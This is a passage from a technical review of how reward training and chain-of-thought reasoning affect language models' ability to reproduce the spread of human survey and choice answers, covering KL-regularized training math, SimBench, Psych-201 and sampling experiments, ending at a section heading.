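The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the new distribution to the original, and $\beta$ sets how much drift costs. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best $\pi$. Differentiating with respect to $\pi(y)$, with a multiplier $\lambda$ to keep the probabilities adding up to 1, gives

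$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$, and collecting everything that doesn't depend on $y$ into a constant $Z$, gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Training multiplies each reply's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1. With the 60/40 split, a reward of 1 for the majority answer A and 0 for B, and a $\beta$ of 0.5, the weight of A is 0.6 × e², or 4.43, and the weight of B is 0.4 × 1. Dividing by their total of 4.83 gives 92% and 8%. If 60% of people choose A, training has moved the model from a perfect match to a total variation distance of 0.32.

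The result depends heavily on $\beta$. With $\beta = 2$, the split is 71/29, while with $\beta = 0.1$, the probability of B is about 3 in 100,000. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the drift penalty as only counteracting a pressure that the reward objective itself creates, so developers have to tune the penalty carefully.

Hu and colleagues use a related theory to explain why, on SimBench, post-training helped on questions where people agree and hurt on questions that divide them. They say pretraining minimizes the divergence in a direction that covers every common answer, while reward training minimizes it in the opposite direction, which favors a single peak. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that this intuition transfers poorly to reward training.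 They show that a penalty in either direction can produce a distribution with one peak, and that the result depends mainly on the strength of the penalty and on how the rewards compare with the original probabilities. The narrow distribution is then the optimum of the objective the developers chose, so a better training algorithm would reach it more exactly.

As GX-Chen and colleagues note, the formula also implies that two answers with the same reward keep their original ratio whatever the value of $\beta$, so a 60/40 split between them would stay 60/40. Nobody can mark a taste in books as correct, so it isn't obvious why training should reward one taste more than another.

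One possible reason is that human raters like typical text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that raters favor replies to which a base model assigns higher probability, even among equally correct ones. If the reward contains a term $\alpha \log \pi_0(y)$, the formula becomes $\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}$. When $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, this squares the probabilities and then rescales them, so a 60/40 split becomes 69/31.

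Rewarding a model for predicting real people might not avoid the problem. Suppose the model gets a reward of 1 whenever its answer matches that of a randomly chosen respondent. Answering A then earns 0.6 on average and answering B earns 0.4. With a $\beta$ of 0.5, the split again becomes about 69/31, and with no penalty it becomes 100/0.

How far this applies to reasoning models has to be tested. Their additional training mostly rewards correct solutions to problems with checkable answers, and *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) cites evidence that it makes their solutions less varied than the base model's. But the formula describes the replies that training rewarded, and we can't tell from it whether a habit learned on algebra carries over to questions about immigration. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* also finds that narrowing isn't universal, since a fine-tuned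 model can be more varied than its target, depending on the model and the data.

### Why a chain of thought need not narrow the answers

After a model has written three paragraphs about why it would choose the cheaper product, its next word is nearly certain. It is tempting to conclude that reasoning destroys variety. But a researcher who samples many answers also samples many chains, and the distribution of answers is an average over them:

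$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_c P(c \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, c)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $c$ a chain of thought and $a$ an answer. Suppose 60% of the chains focus on price and lead to the cheaper product 98% of the time, while the other 40% focus on quality and lead to the other product 98% of the time. The cheaper product then gets 0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.02, or 59.6% of the answers. The answer is nearly certain once a chain is complete, yet the split in the answers is close to the 60/40 split in the chains. About 92% of the variance in the answers comes from differences between chains, and 8% from uncertainty at the end of a chain.

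If 95% of the reasoning chains focus on price, the model picks the cheaper product 93% of the time. So its answers vary the way people's do only if its reasoning chains vary the way people's reasons do.

The reward formula leads to the same conclusion. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the formula multiplies the probability of every reasoning chain that ends in A by the same factor. The total probability of A therefore changes as much as it would in a model that answers directly, so the chain does not in itself add to the narrowing.

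A chain of reasoning can also restore variety to a model's answers. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) told models to write a random string, then do arithmetic on it to choose among options with given probabilities. They ran each task ten times, with 100 answers per run, and measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the target, using natural logarithms. When GPT-4o had to answer heads 30% of the time and tails 70%, its divergence with an ordinary prompt was 0.117, the same as if it had answered tails every time. The random string method reduced this to 0.010. The same method reduced the divergence of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, from 0.070 to 0.0015, about as close to the target as a computer's random number generator, which scored 0.0019.

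The method works because biases in the string cancel out. If each character's code independently has a 70% chance of being odd, the sum of ten codes is odd 49.995% of the time. Misaki and Akiba prove that the remaining bias shrinks as the string grows, even when the characters are somewhat correlated. They also found that another reasoning model, s1.1-32B, produced more evenly spread random numbers when they let it reason for longer. Because these tasks supply the target probabilities, they show that a chain can generate variety but don't test whether a model has the right probabilities for a human population.

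When models reason in the ordinary way, their answers vary less than people's. Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, gave people and models 270 puzzles, each with three to eight valid solutions. In all five puzzle families, the models' solutions were less diverse than people's, and the models resembled each other far more than they resembled people. The puzzles don't measure preferences, but they isolate the choice among equally good answers, where equal rewards should not have reduced variety.

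### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) tested variety directly in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. Most of their experiments used GPT-4o, which is instruction-tuned (post-trained to follow instructions) but is not a reasoning model.

The researchers first gave the model a distribution and asked it 200 times for a single draw. For a 70/30 split between A and B, it answered A all 200 times. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B all 200 times, so it was using the percentages to pick the more likely option instead of sampling. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls. When the prompt ruled out 42, it gave 37 in 52% of calls.

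Changing the sampling settings couldn't fix this. Raising the temperature flattens a model's token probabilities before it samples from them. In the 70/30 task, the log probabilities of A and B differed by 14.75, but they should have differed by log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. Reducing the difference to 0.85 would take a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI allows at most 2.

Jang and colleagues then compared ten ways of asking on five target distributions: equal shares for the numbers 1 to 5, a fair coin, a 70/30 split, and two uneven distributions over five options. The table gives the average total variation distance for five of the ten ways.

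| Prompt to GPT-4o | Distance from target |
|---|---|
| One draw, no further help | 0.52 |
| One draw, after reasoning silently | 0.43 |
| One draw, after writing out a sampling procedure | 0.48 |
| Twenty draws in one reply | 0.03 |
| Stated distribution | 0.03 |

The model could therefore describe the distributions almost perfectly. Its lists of twenty draws weren't really random either. The order was nearly identical from one list to the next, and for the fair coin the model tended to alternate heads and tails. It was constructing a sequence with the right proportions. This fits the theory of narrowing because the theory concerns whole replies, and a model that always gives the same reply can still be accurate if that reply contains a distribution.

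The prompt for silent reasoning told the model to go through four steps silently and report only the result. Because the model did not write out its reasoning, this did not test chain of thought as usually understood. Most of the improvement came from the coin flips.

The written procedure was a chain of thought in which the model had to list the cumulative probabilities, draw a number $u$ between 0 and 1, and choose the option whose range contained $u$. Jang and colleagues read the $u$ values in 1,000 of these chains and found two faults. First, the numbers weren't random. In the 70/30 task they ranged only from 0.23 to 0.65, all below the 0.70 cutoff, so the model followed the procedure correctly and answered A every time. Second, in two of the tasks with five options, the model's answer agreed with $u$ in only 37.5% and 20% of the chains.

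Here the average is taken over chains that vary too little. Misaki and Akiba's random strings largely fixed this failure in the same model that Jang and colleagues used, so Jang and colleagues' conclusion that such procedures can't fix it is too strong. A long string dilutes the model's bias, which a single number carries in full.

To find the source of the failure, Jang and colleagues compared three base models of seven or eight billion parameters with their instruction-tuned versions. The average distance rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5. The base models saw three worked examples and the tuned ones saw none, which could have affected the comparison. So the researchers also held the prompt fixed and gradually added the weight changes from tuning to Qwen2.5, and the distance rose from 0.20 to 0.46.

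The most detailed evidence comes from OLMo-2, whose developers have published every training stage. The base model's distance was 0.236, and it rose to 0.321 after training on example replies, 0.411 after training on pairs of better and worse replies, and 0.442 after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. That last stage is the closest to the training that produces reasoning models, and it added the least. The reward formula can't be the whole explanation, because the largest increases came earlier and Mistral's developers describe no stage of reinforcement learning from human ratings. Training on example replies uses the same loss as pretraining, so the likely cause at that stage is the data. If each instruction comes with one good reply, the distribution to be learned is already narrow.

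The same failure appears in opinion surveys. Jang and colleagues used 100 Pew questions with five-point answer scales and 100 personas that each listed six traits. When they asked the same persona a question 50 times, GPT-4o gave the same answer every time in 57% of the cases they checked. The distance from Pew's results was 0.46 for the pooled answers and 0.22 for a stated distribution. Drawing the personas from the people who had answered each question did not help (0.48). The stated distribution came from a population prompt without personas, so this comparison changes both the use of personas and the form of the answer, unlike the comparisons for coin flips and number draws.

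When the application needs an answer from each persona, the researchers suggest varying the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt. This reduced the distance from 0.46 to 0.36. It also brought the gaps between Democrats and Republicans closer to the real ones, which random noise would not have done. Changing spacing and punctuation had little effect. If varied text before the answer can restore realistic disagreement, varied chains of thought might too.

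Newer and larger models also have this problem, to different degrees. Over the same five targets, the average distance was 0.47 for single draws from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.29 for single draws from GPT-5.4. Both models matched the targets almost exactly when they wrote twenty draws in one reply.

### Simulated reasons in a model of real choices

Even if a model's reasoning chains vary enough, they may contain the wrong reasons for the person simulated. *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (Pandey and Jajoo, 2026) tested this with 94 women in India, who each looked at three sunscreens: an Ayurvedic one at 499 rupees, a dermatologist's at 699 and a Korean one at 1,299. For each, they rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to buy it, then explained why.

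Language models coded each explanation on seven kinds of reason, such as price, trust in the evidence and feel on the skin. A reason was coded +1 if it favored buying, −1 if it weighed against buying and 0 if the woman didn't mention it. The coding models didn't see the ratings. Pandey and Jajoo then fitted a regression that predicts the rating from the woman's background, her sunscreen habits, the product and the coded reasons, and tested it on women left out of the fitting. Its predictions were off by 0.863 points on average without the reasons and by 0.625 with them.

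The main test kept this choice model fixed and replaced the human reasons with simulated ones. A model from the GPT-5 family received everything the regression used except the reasons, along with the list of possible reasons, and predicted which ones the woman would give. On 30 deliberately difficult cases, the choice model made these errors:

| Reasons given to the choice model | Average error (points) |
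|---|---|
| The woman's own | 1.278 |
| None | 1.760 |
| Human reasons shuffled between cases | 1.853 |
| Simulated | 2.276 |

Predictions were worse with simulated reasons than with no reasons or with somebody else's reasons. Reasons extracted from simulated survey replies by another model, Gemma 4, also often worsened the predictions. Pandey and Jajoo call the usual fault "concept echoing," in which the model repeats the product's selling points as the customer's reasons. For example, one woman doubted that plant ingredients could protect her skin, but a simulation may count those ingredients in the product's favor because the advertisement presents them as a benefit.

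In the difficult cases, the model found 62.5% of the reasons the women gave, but only 21% of the reasons it listed were right. That implies it listed roughly three times as many as they did. The regression was fitted to data from people who each mentioned a few reasons, so a long list of selling points would push its predictions too high. Some of the damage might therefore disappear if the model listed fewer reasons.

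The human reasons also had an advantage that no simulator could have, because the women wrote them after giving their ratings. The reasons may therefore partly be justifications of those ratings, which would help to predict them. The study is small, covers a single product category, and tests whether simulated reasons are accurate, not whether a model answers better after writing them.

Pandey and Jajoo also simulated each woman as a skeptic, as an enthusiast and as someone in between. Choosing the version that best matched her real answer gave much better predictions than averaging the three, but no method without access to that answer did much better than averaging. The simulator could produce suitable reasons but could not match them to the right women. This is a serious problem for simulating individuals but a smaller one for simulating a population, where only the overall mix of reasons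 has to be right.

### What each account predicts

If reasoning helps by letting the model recall knowledge and do arithmetic, a larger reasoning budget should improve the distributions it states, especially for groups made up of very different subgroups. It should help little when the model lacks the relevant facts, or when it knows the answer well enough to give it correctly without reasoning.

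If reasoning training narrows a model's answers, its sampled answers should vary less than those of a matched model without that training, even at the lowest reasoning budget. Raising the budget need not narrow them further. The narrowing should harm the simulation most on questions that divide people, and could even improve the match where most people agree. The harm should be much smaller when the model is asked to state the distribution of answers directly.

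If reasoning makes simulated people too rational, the effect should appear within a single model. Fidelity should fall when a researcher asks for written steps or raises the reasoning budget, and the errors should be towards the choice that someone calculating carefully would make. Fidelity should fall more for gambles and strategic games than for questions about religion or party. Asking the model to state the distribution of answers would not avoid the problem, because a model that overestimates how carefully people think will also overestimate the share who choose sensibly.

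If the distribution of answers is an average over reasoning chains, then where sampled answers vary too little, nearly all the chains should raise the same considerations. Researchers could check this by reading the chains. Prompts that make the considerations more varied should also restore some of the spread without any change in the reasoning budget.

A finding of no effect is harder to interpret, because the benefit of added knowledge and the harm of excess rationality could cancel out. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports that Pew Research Center found simulated answers matched human ones about equally often at low, medium and high reasoning settings. To tell whether reasoning had no effect or two opposite effects, researchers would need separate results for questions on which people agree and questions on which they are divided, and a measure of how much the answers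 vary as well as the match rate.

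## Benchmarks that compare many models

Most studies of simulated answers test a few models on a single survey, so when two studies disagree, it's hard to tell whether the models, the questions or the prompts are responsible. A benchmark gives many models the same questions and scores them all in the same way. SimBench, by Hu and colleagues, covers 45 models. A model scores 0 if it does no better than predicting an equal share of people for every answer, and 100 if its predictions match the real shares perfectly. Hu and colleagues also report how the results differ between questions on which people agree and questions that divide them.

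### What SimBench asks

SimBench's 20 datasets cover people in more than 130 countries. Several are large opinion surveys from the United States, Europe, Africa and Latin America. The rest include choices between gambles, moral dilemmas, personality tests, ratings of jokes and general-knowledge quizzes. Hu and colleagues turned every dataset into multiple-choice questions in English.

SimBench has two parts. In the first, which has 7,167 test cases, the model simulates all of a dataset's participants, whom the prompt describes in a line such as "You are an Amazon Mechanical Turk worker based in the United States". In the second, which has 6,343 cases from five large surveys, the prompt adds one characteristic, such as an age between 30 and 49. For this part, the researchers chose questions on which demographic groups differ most, which makes it a hard test.

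Both parts use population prompts. Post-trained models generate an estimate of the percentage of the group that would choose each option. Base models follow such instructions less reliably, so the researchers use the token probabilities of the option letters instead.

### A best score of 40.8 in 2025

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had the highest score, 40.80, with its reasoning turned off. Its average total variation distance from the human answers was 0.191, compared with 0.348 for a baseline that gives each answer option an equal share. GPT-4.1 scored 34.55 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 34.52. Of the 45 models, 34 scored below 20, and ten of those scored below 0. Hu and colleagues first posted these results in October 2025, and the newest models tested came out in April 2025, so the top score is a poor guide to what the models of late 2026 can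 do.

Larger models did better. Among the post-trained Llama 3.1 models, the score rose from −0.15 with 8 billion parameters to 16.56 with 70 billion and 28.40 with 405 billion, or about 15 to 18 points for every tenfold increase in size. Gemma 3, one of the exceptions, scored the same with 27 billion parameters as with 12 billion.

The average also combines very different scores across tasks. Claude scored 67.2 on the Pew questions that Santurkar and colleagues collected, but 44.5 on the European Social Survey and 19.6 on Latinobarómetro, a survey of Latin America. It scored 5.5 on choices between gambles and −38.2 on the Moral Machine dilemmas, where people decide whom a self-driving car should spare. It also did worse than predicting equal shares for every answer on a test of Machiavellianism, in which people rate statements in favor of manipulating others. Hu and colleagues suggest that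 training models to behave well makes it harder for them to simulate people who hold such views.

The result on US opinion is somewhat encouraging for pollsters, but the Pew questions are also among those most likely to appear in the models' training data. The researchers argue that a model that had memorized the answers would have scored much closer to 100. That rules out complete memorization, but a model that remembered some published results could still have scored much higher because of them.

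### What reasoning did to the average

Hu and colleagues made four direct tests of reasoning, two by changing the reasoning setting and two by changing the prompt.

| Model | Change | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Reasoning effort from low to high | 27.77 | 28.99 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Reasoning budget from none to 4,000 tokens | 40.80 | 39.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | Prompt asks for written steps | 34.55 | 33.11 |
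| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | Prompt asks for written steps | 32.89 | 33.16 |

None of these changes is larger than 1.5 points. The confidence intervals for o4-mini overlap, while Claude's small loss is statistically significant. The researchers treated the two runs as independent samples in their significance tests, but both runs used the same questions, so a paired test might have found more of the differences significant. All of the differences are small compared with the 12-point gap between the two larger Llama models.

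The prompt for written steps favored reasoning because it included instructions to think about how people with the group's characteristics would reason and to consider different perspectives within the group. If a model fails only because it doesn't account for differences among people, this prompt should have helped.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.6 points higher than DeepSeek-V3-0324, a small but statistically significant difference. The two models are close to a matched pair, because DeepSeek built both from the same base model but trained only R1 to reason at length before answering. The match isn't exact, since V3-0324's post-training borrowed some techniques from R1's.

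All of these models stated their distributions, a format in which the narrowing caused by reward training should do the least damage. The results are therefore weak evidence about how reasoning affects sampled answers, but better evidence about the other two accounts. Recalled knowledge should have made the stated distributions more accurate, and excess rationality should have made them less accurate. On average, accuracy changed little in either direction.

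### Opposite effects behind the average

Scores for individual datasets changed much more than the average did. The table shows nine of the 20 datasets from the first part of SimBench.

| Dataset | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with reasoning | DeepSeek, V3-0324 and R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Choices between gambles (Choices13k) | 5.5 → 15.8 | −18.0 → 10.8 |
| Ratings of jokes (Jester) | −19.2 → −12.9 | −25.0 → −15.5 |
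| Generalizing from example numbers (NumberGame) | 19.4 → 24.4 | 17.3 → 21.8 |
| General knowledge (OSPsychMGKT) | 53.0 → 56.4 | 49.4 → 57.6 |
| US opinion (OpinionQA) | 67.2 → 66.3 | 59.1 → 60.9 |
| African opinion (Afrobarometer) | 47.8 → 48.2 | 45.9 → 43.7 |
| European opinion (ESS) | 44.5 → 44.4 | 34.8 → 32.3 |
| Machiavellianism (OSPsychMACH) | −9.2 → −19.3 | −22.7 → −33.4 |
| Moral dilemmas (MoralMachine) | −38.2 → −56.7 | −11.4 → −28.2 |

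Claude and DeepSeek changed in much the same way. Their changes across all 20 datasets correlate at 0.81, and still at 0.65 without the gambles and moral dilemmas, which changed the most. This agreement is unlikely to be due to chance, so reasoning probably has real effects on stated distributions that cancel out in the average.

Reasoning improved the scores on gambles, which is the opposite of what one would expect if it makes simulated people too rational. One question offers a choice between a machine that pays $26 with a 95% chance and otherwise loses $1, and a machine that always pays $21 or $23. The first pays $24.65 on average and the second $21.10. People can sense that the first is better without calculating this, but a model that answers immediately may get it wrong. Reasoning may have helped by letting the models work out which gamble was more attractive. Even so, the scores of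 15.8 and 10.8 are only a little better than the score for giving each option an equal share.

On the moral dilemmas, the models may have reasoned to a principle, such as saving the most people, and then overestimated how many people would follow it. That would be the excess rationality Hu and colleagues meant, but confirming it would require reading the chains of thought.

Scores on opinion surveys, the main commercial use of silicon sampling, hardly changed. On the six large public opinion datasets, Claude's score changed by at most 1.4 points and DeepSeek's by at most 3.6, and ten of the twelve scores fell.

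The second part of SimBench offers some evidence that reasoning models apply personas too consistently. When Claude simulated a specific group instead of the general population on the same questions, its score fell by 3.1 points without reasoning and 4.6 with it. DeepSeek-V3's score fell by 1.3 points and R1's by 3.8. o4-mini doesn't fit this pattern, since raising its reasoning effort reduced its average distance from 0.226 to 0.214 on specific groups and left it almost unchanged on general populations. Across models, the drop in score was largest for groups defined by how religious they are (9.9 points) and smallest for groups defined by gender (1.2).

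### Questions that divide people

Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions and grouped the questions by the normalized entropy of the human answers. On questions where nearly everyone agreed, post-training raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank steadily as people disagreed more and reached zero at an entropy of about 0.8. Above that, post-training lowered the score. The correlation between entropy and gain was −0.942.

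For a question with two options, an entropy of 0.8 means a split of about 76 to 24. Most questions that people argue about in politics are more evenly divided.

The correlation is so strong partly because it is based on averages over groups of questions. For individual questions the pattern is much noisier. A regression predicting the distance from human entropy, the dataset and the model explained only 17% of the variation.

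The advantage of base models on divided questions may also reflect less knowledge than it seems, because guessing equal shares for every answer works well on those questions too. The best base model scored 15.90 and many scored below 10, so on average their predictions were not much better than that guess. Some of their success on divided questions probably comes from spreading probability widely on every question.

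Hu and colleagues then used a mediation analysis to separate the part of post-training's effect on scores that passes through the entropy of the model's predictions from the part that doesn't. Post-training lowered entropy by 0.11, and each additional unit of entropy was associated with a score 15.60 points higher. Multiplying the two (before rounding) gives an indirect effect of −1.74 points. With entropy held constant, post-trained models scored 6.46 points higher, so the net gain was 4.72 points.

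The researchers attribute the 6.46 points mainly to better instruction following. But the post-trained models also had an easier way to answer, because they stated their distributions, while the researchers derived the base models' distributions from token probabilities. When the researchers used token probabilities for the post-trained models too, those models' scores fell sharply, in many cases to far below zero. The 6.46 points therefore combine the effects of training and answer format, and the analysis can't separate them.

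SimBench's scores for OLMo-2, the model family with published training stages, show where the changes happen.

| Stage | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.56 | 13.83 | 15.90 |
| After training on example replies | −11.36 | −20.54 | 11.28 |
| After training on better and worse replies | −19.62 | 9.42 | 19.80 |
| After reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | −21.36 | 9.59 | 18.32 |

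The last stage, which resembles the training of reasoning models, changed the score by less than two points at every model size. Training on example replies lowered the 13-billion-parameter model's score by 34 points, although this figure also includes the effect of the change in answer format. Jang and colleagues found that the stages' effects ranked in the same order when they asked OLMo-2 to sample from known distributions.

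### Why knowledge might help when reasoning doesn't

SimBench scores correlate strongly with MMLU-Pro scores (r = 0.94 across eight models), so it seems odd that letting a model reason more doesn't raise its SimBench score.

The correlation is across different models, though, and three of the eight are Llama 3.1 models of different sizes. A larger model learns more facts in pretraining, including facts about what people think, and those facts help on both tests. A larger reasoning budget only gives the model more opportunity to use the facts it has, and stating a few percentages may not require much reasoning. Claude had apparently learned roughly how Americans answer Pew's questions and could give the percentages immediately.

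The evidence that knowledge matters more than mathematical skill is weaker than the two correlations suggest, because they are based on only eight models and their 95% confidence intervals overlap. The interval runs from about 0.69 to 0.99 for MMLU-Pro and from about −0.34 to 0.88 for competition mathematics, where the correlation was 0.48. The correlations for two other tests, of graduate-level science (0.86) and instruction following (0.79), fall between those for MMLU-Pro and competition mathematics.

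### Predicting 26 million human answers

A larger comparison of base and post-trained models, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), appears to contradict SimBench's ranking. It introduces Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million answers. Each transcript records one person's whole session. In one experiment, people pressed one key if a word existed in English and another if it didn't. One participant rejected the real word "seaplane", and a good model of people has to assign some probability to mistakes like that.

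The researchers measured how much probability each model gave to what the person actually did next, given everything earlier in the transcript. The score is the average negative log-likelihood

$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log P(a_n \mid \text{instructions and earlier trials})$$

where $a_n$ is the person's $n$th answer, and lower is better. The best model, the base version of Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters, averaged 1.557, which corresponds to a typical probability of 21% for the human answer.

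In the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families, base models predicted people better than their post-trained versions in nearly every comparison. Binz and colleagues measure the gap with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The gap averaged 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to process images. These gaps are consistent but not large, since 0.2 is conventionally considered a small effect. The gap for instruction-trained Qwen models has grown from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.04 in version 2.5, 0.13 in the third generation and 0.16 in version 3.5, even though the base models kept improving.

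Post-training also changed which answers the models considered most likely, so narrowing alone can't explain the gap. On tasks with a fixed set of options, the researchers found that a model's top choice matched people's answers less often after post-training. If post-training had only made the model more certain of the answer it already favored, its top choice would have stayed the same and matched just as often.

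This is good evidence about training to reason, because each reasoning model is compared with its own base model. It isn't evidence about reasoning before an answer, because the researchers scored the human answers directly in the transcript, so the reasoning models couldn't write a chain of thought first. The difference between 0.14 and 0.11 also doesn't measure how much training to reason adds to ordinary instruction training, since the two averages may cover different sets of models.

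The harm also varied by type of experiment. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports an average gap of 0.18 for experiments on language, 0.12 for reasoning problems and 0.06 for economic games. Economic games are closer to preferences than word recognition is, so the overall averages may overstate the harm to simulated preferences.

Adding the participant's age, gender, nationality and similar details made almost no difference to the predictions, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02. Binz and colleagues take this as a challenge to using personas to predict individuals. The test is demanding, though, because the model has already seen the person's earlier answers, which probably predict the next one better than age or nationality would. The finding may not apply to a pollster who has only demographics.

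### Why the two studies seem to disagree

On SimBench, the best simulators are post-trained models, and above about 10 billion parameters, post-trained models generally do better than their base versions. On Psych-201, base models do better at every size. Three differences between the studies help to explain the conflicting results.

In SimBench, models predict the distribution of a group's answers and are scored by its total variation distance from the actual distribution, which can't exceed 1. Psych-201 scores predictions of one person's answers at a time, with no upper limit on the penalty for a confident error. A model that gives 99% probability to the wrong one of two options loses 4.6 on that answer, while one that gives it 60% loses 0.9. Models in Psych-201 also have the person's previous answers to learn from, whereas those in SimBench have only a description of the group.

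The most important difference is probably the answer format. Binz and colleagues read token probabilities from base and post-trained models alike. SimBench lets post-trained models state a distribution, and when Hu and colleagues took that advantage away, most of the post-trained models' lead went with it. The two studies are therefore compatible. Post-training seems to damage a model's token probabilities as predictions of people, while leaving it able, if it is large enough, to describe a group's answers well. (As for other kinds of post-training, Binz and colleagues found that Centaur, a model fine-tuned on psychology experiments, did better than its base model on new tasks.)

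### Reasoning and direct answers in matched models

*Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, including two sizes of Qwen3. Alibaba offers each size in an "Instruct" version, which answers directly, and a "Thinking" version, which reasons first. These models gave individual answers instead of stating distributions. The table shows the total variation distance between their pooled answers and people's when the prompt didn't describe the person.

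| Question | 30 billion: Instruct | 30 billion: Thinking | 235 billion: Instruct | 235 billion: Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party preference | 0.378 | 0.527 | 0.271 | 0.475 |
| Immigration | 0.396 | 0.181 | 0.482 | 0.578 |
| Religion | 0.403 | 0.443 | 0.263 | 0.173 |
| Reactions to a company's stock collapse | 0.513 | 0.647 | 0.684 | 0.831 |

The reasoning version was further from people in six of the eight comparisons. Its average distance was 0.48, compared with 0.42 for the direct version. But the two exceptions are large, and the models were given no persona, so these figures describe their default answers. When the researchers added facts about each respondent and measured how often the model predicted that person's answer, neither version was consistently better.

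Wang and colleagues also found that a change that made individual predictions more accurate could make the pooled answers less like the population's. Simulating more people didn't fix this. The distance to the human distribution stabilized after about 50 to 100 simulated people. Adding more reduced random variation but not bias, so a panel of 10,000 simulated respondents can look precise but be no more accurate than a panel of 100.

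### Newer and stronger models

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie et al., 2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 12 tasks. In most of them, a model predicts a person's move in an economic game or answer on a personality questionnaire, and the benchmark scores both the individual predictions and their distribution. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 stood out on the leaderboards, which rank models by how often they beat one another and so don't measure how close any of them is to people.

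General-purpose models predicted the population average more accurately than models trained on behavioral data, but underestimated how much people differ. The behavioral models preserved more of this variation but were often worse at predicting individuals. Variance collapse therefore persists in models about a year newer than SimBench's.

Simulations may even be less accurate with the strongest models. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) simulated the participants in 15 social science studies. The effects simulated with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, differed from the real ones by an average of 0.798 in Cohen's *d*. Three frontier models had average errors between 1.254 and 3.895. Their answer distributions were also further from the human ones, and in one study all three gave identical answers for every participant in the same experimental condition.

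The lack of variety explains part of the error in effect sizes. If a model gets both averages right but its answers have half the spread of human answers, the resulting Cohen's *d* will be twice as large as the real one. But the error in the distributions also increased, which is hard to reconcile with SimBench, where more capable models generally did better. The difference could again come from how the researchers asked the questions. A stronger model may be better at describing a population but worse at producing varied members of it. Showing this would require testing the same models both ways on the same questions.

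There was a hint of this split in an earlier benchmark, *Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025). It gave models partial profiles of people from 11 public datasets and asked them to fill in the missing answers. It scored multiple-choice questions by how often the model predicted the person's answer correctly, and numerical questions by how closely the model's answers matched the real distribution. On the ANES, the US election survey, GPT-4 Turbo predicted 83.6% of individual answers correctly, compared with 78.5% for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. But on numerical questions, without worked examples, GPT-4 Turbo matched the distribution less closely than GPT-3.5 Turbo on five of the seven datasets. Some of those differences are within the variation between runs, so this is weak evidence on its own.

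### Whether models agree with one another

*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, from October 2026, tests whether capable models give similar distributions. If they do, a researcher could choose one by price. The paper compares nine open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. It describes travelers of different ages and education levels, and asks each model for the probability that a traveler at a given airport would fly to each of 300 other airports. It repeats the exercise with restaurants and consumer products.

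Each model gave fairly consistent answers when the same prompt was repeated 20 times. The most likely destinations settled quickly, and most of the remaining variation was among unlikely ones. The smallest Llama model was the least stable. It listed 29 destinations in its first reply and 100 different ones across all 20 replies, compared with 19 and 32 for the 70-billion-parameter model.

Answers varied more between Llama models of different sizes than they did when the traveler, setting or season in a model's prompt changed. The Jensen-Shannon divergence was 0.36 to 0.50 between the Llama models, compared with 0.13 to 0.33 for the prompt changes. The Llama models also rarely had the same five most likely destinations. Models within the Qwen and Mistral families differed from each other too, but less.

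The experiment didn't compare the models with real travelers, but disagreement this large limits how accurate they can all be. The Jensen-Shannon distance, the square root of the divergence, obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between two models can't be larger than the sum of their distances from the human answers. Divergences of 0.36 to 0.50 correspond to distances of about 0.60 to 0.71, so in a typical pair at least one model must be at least half that distance, about 0.30 to 0.35, from the human answers. Repeating the prompt many times with only one of the models would produce stable answers and wouldn't reveal the error.

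## Experiments on consumer and design choices

Companies that simulate customers usually want to predict specific choices, such as which page layout users will prefer or which promotion will sell more noodles. Three studies compared models with real human choices like these, but they disagree about whether reasoning helps. A study of visual design concludes that reasoning makes no real difference, a study of noodle purchases concludes that it hurts, and a study of home heating concludes that it helps a great deal. They disagree mostly because the researchers in each study changed something different and called it reasoning.

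### Choosing between designs

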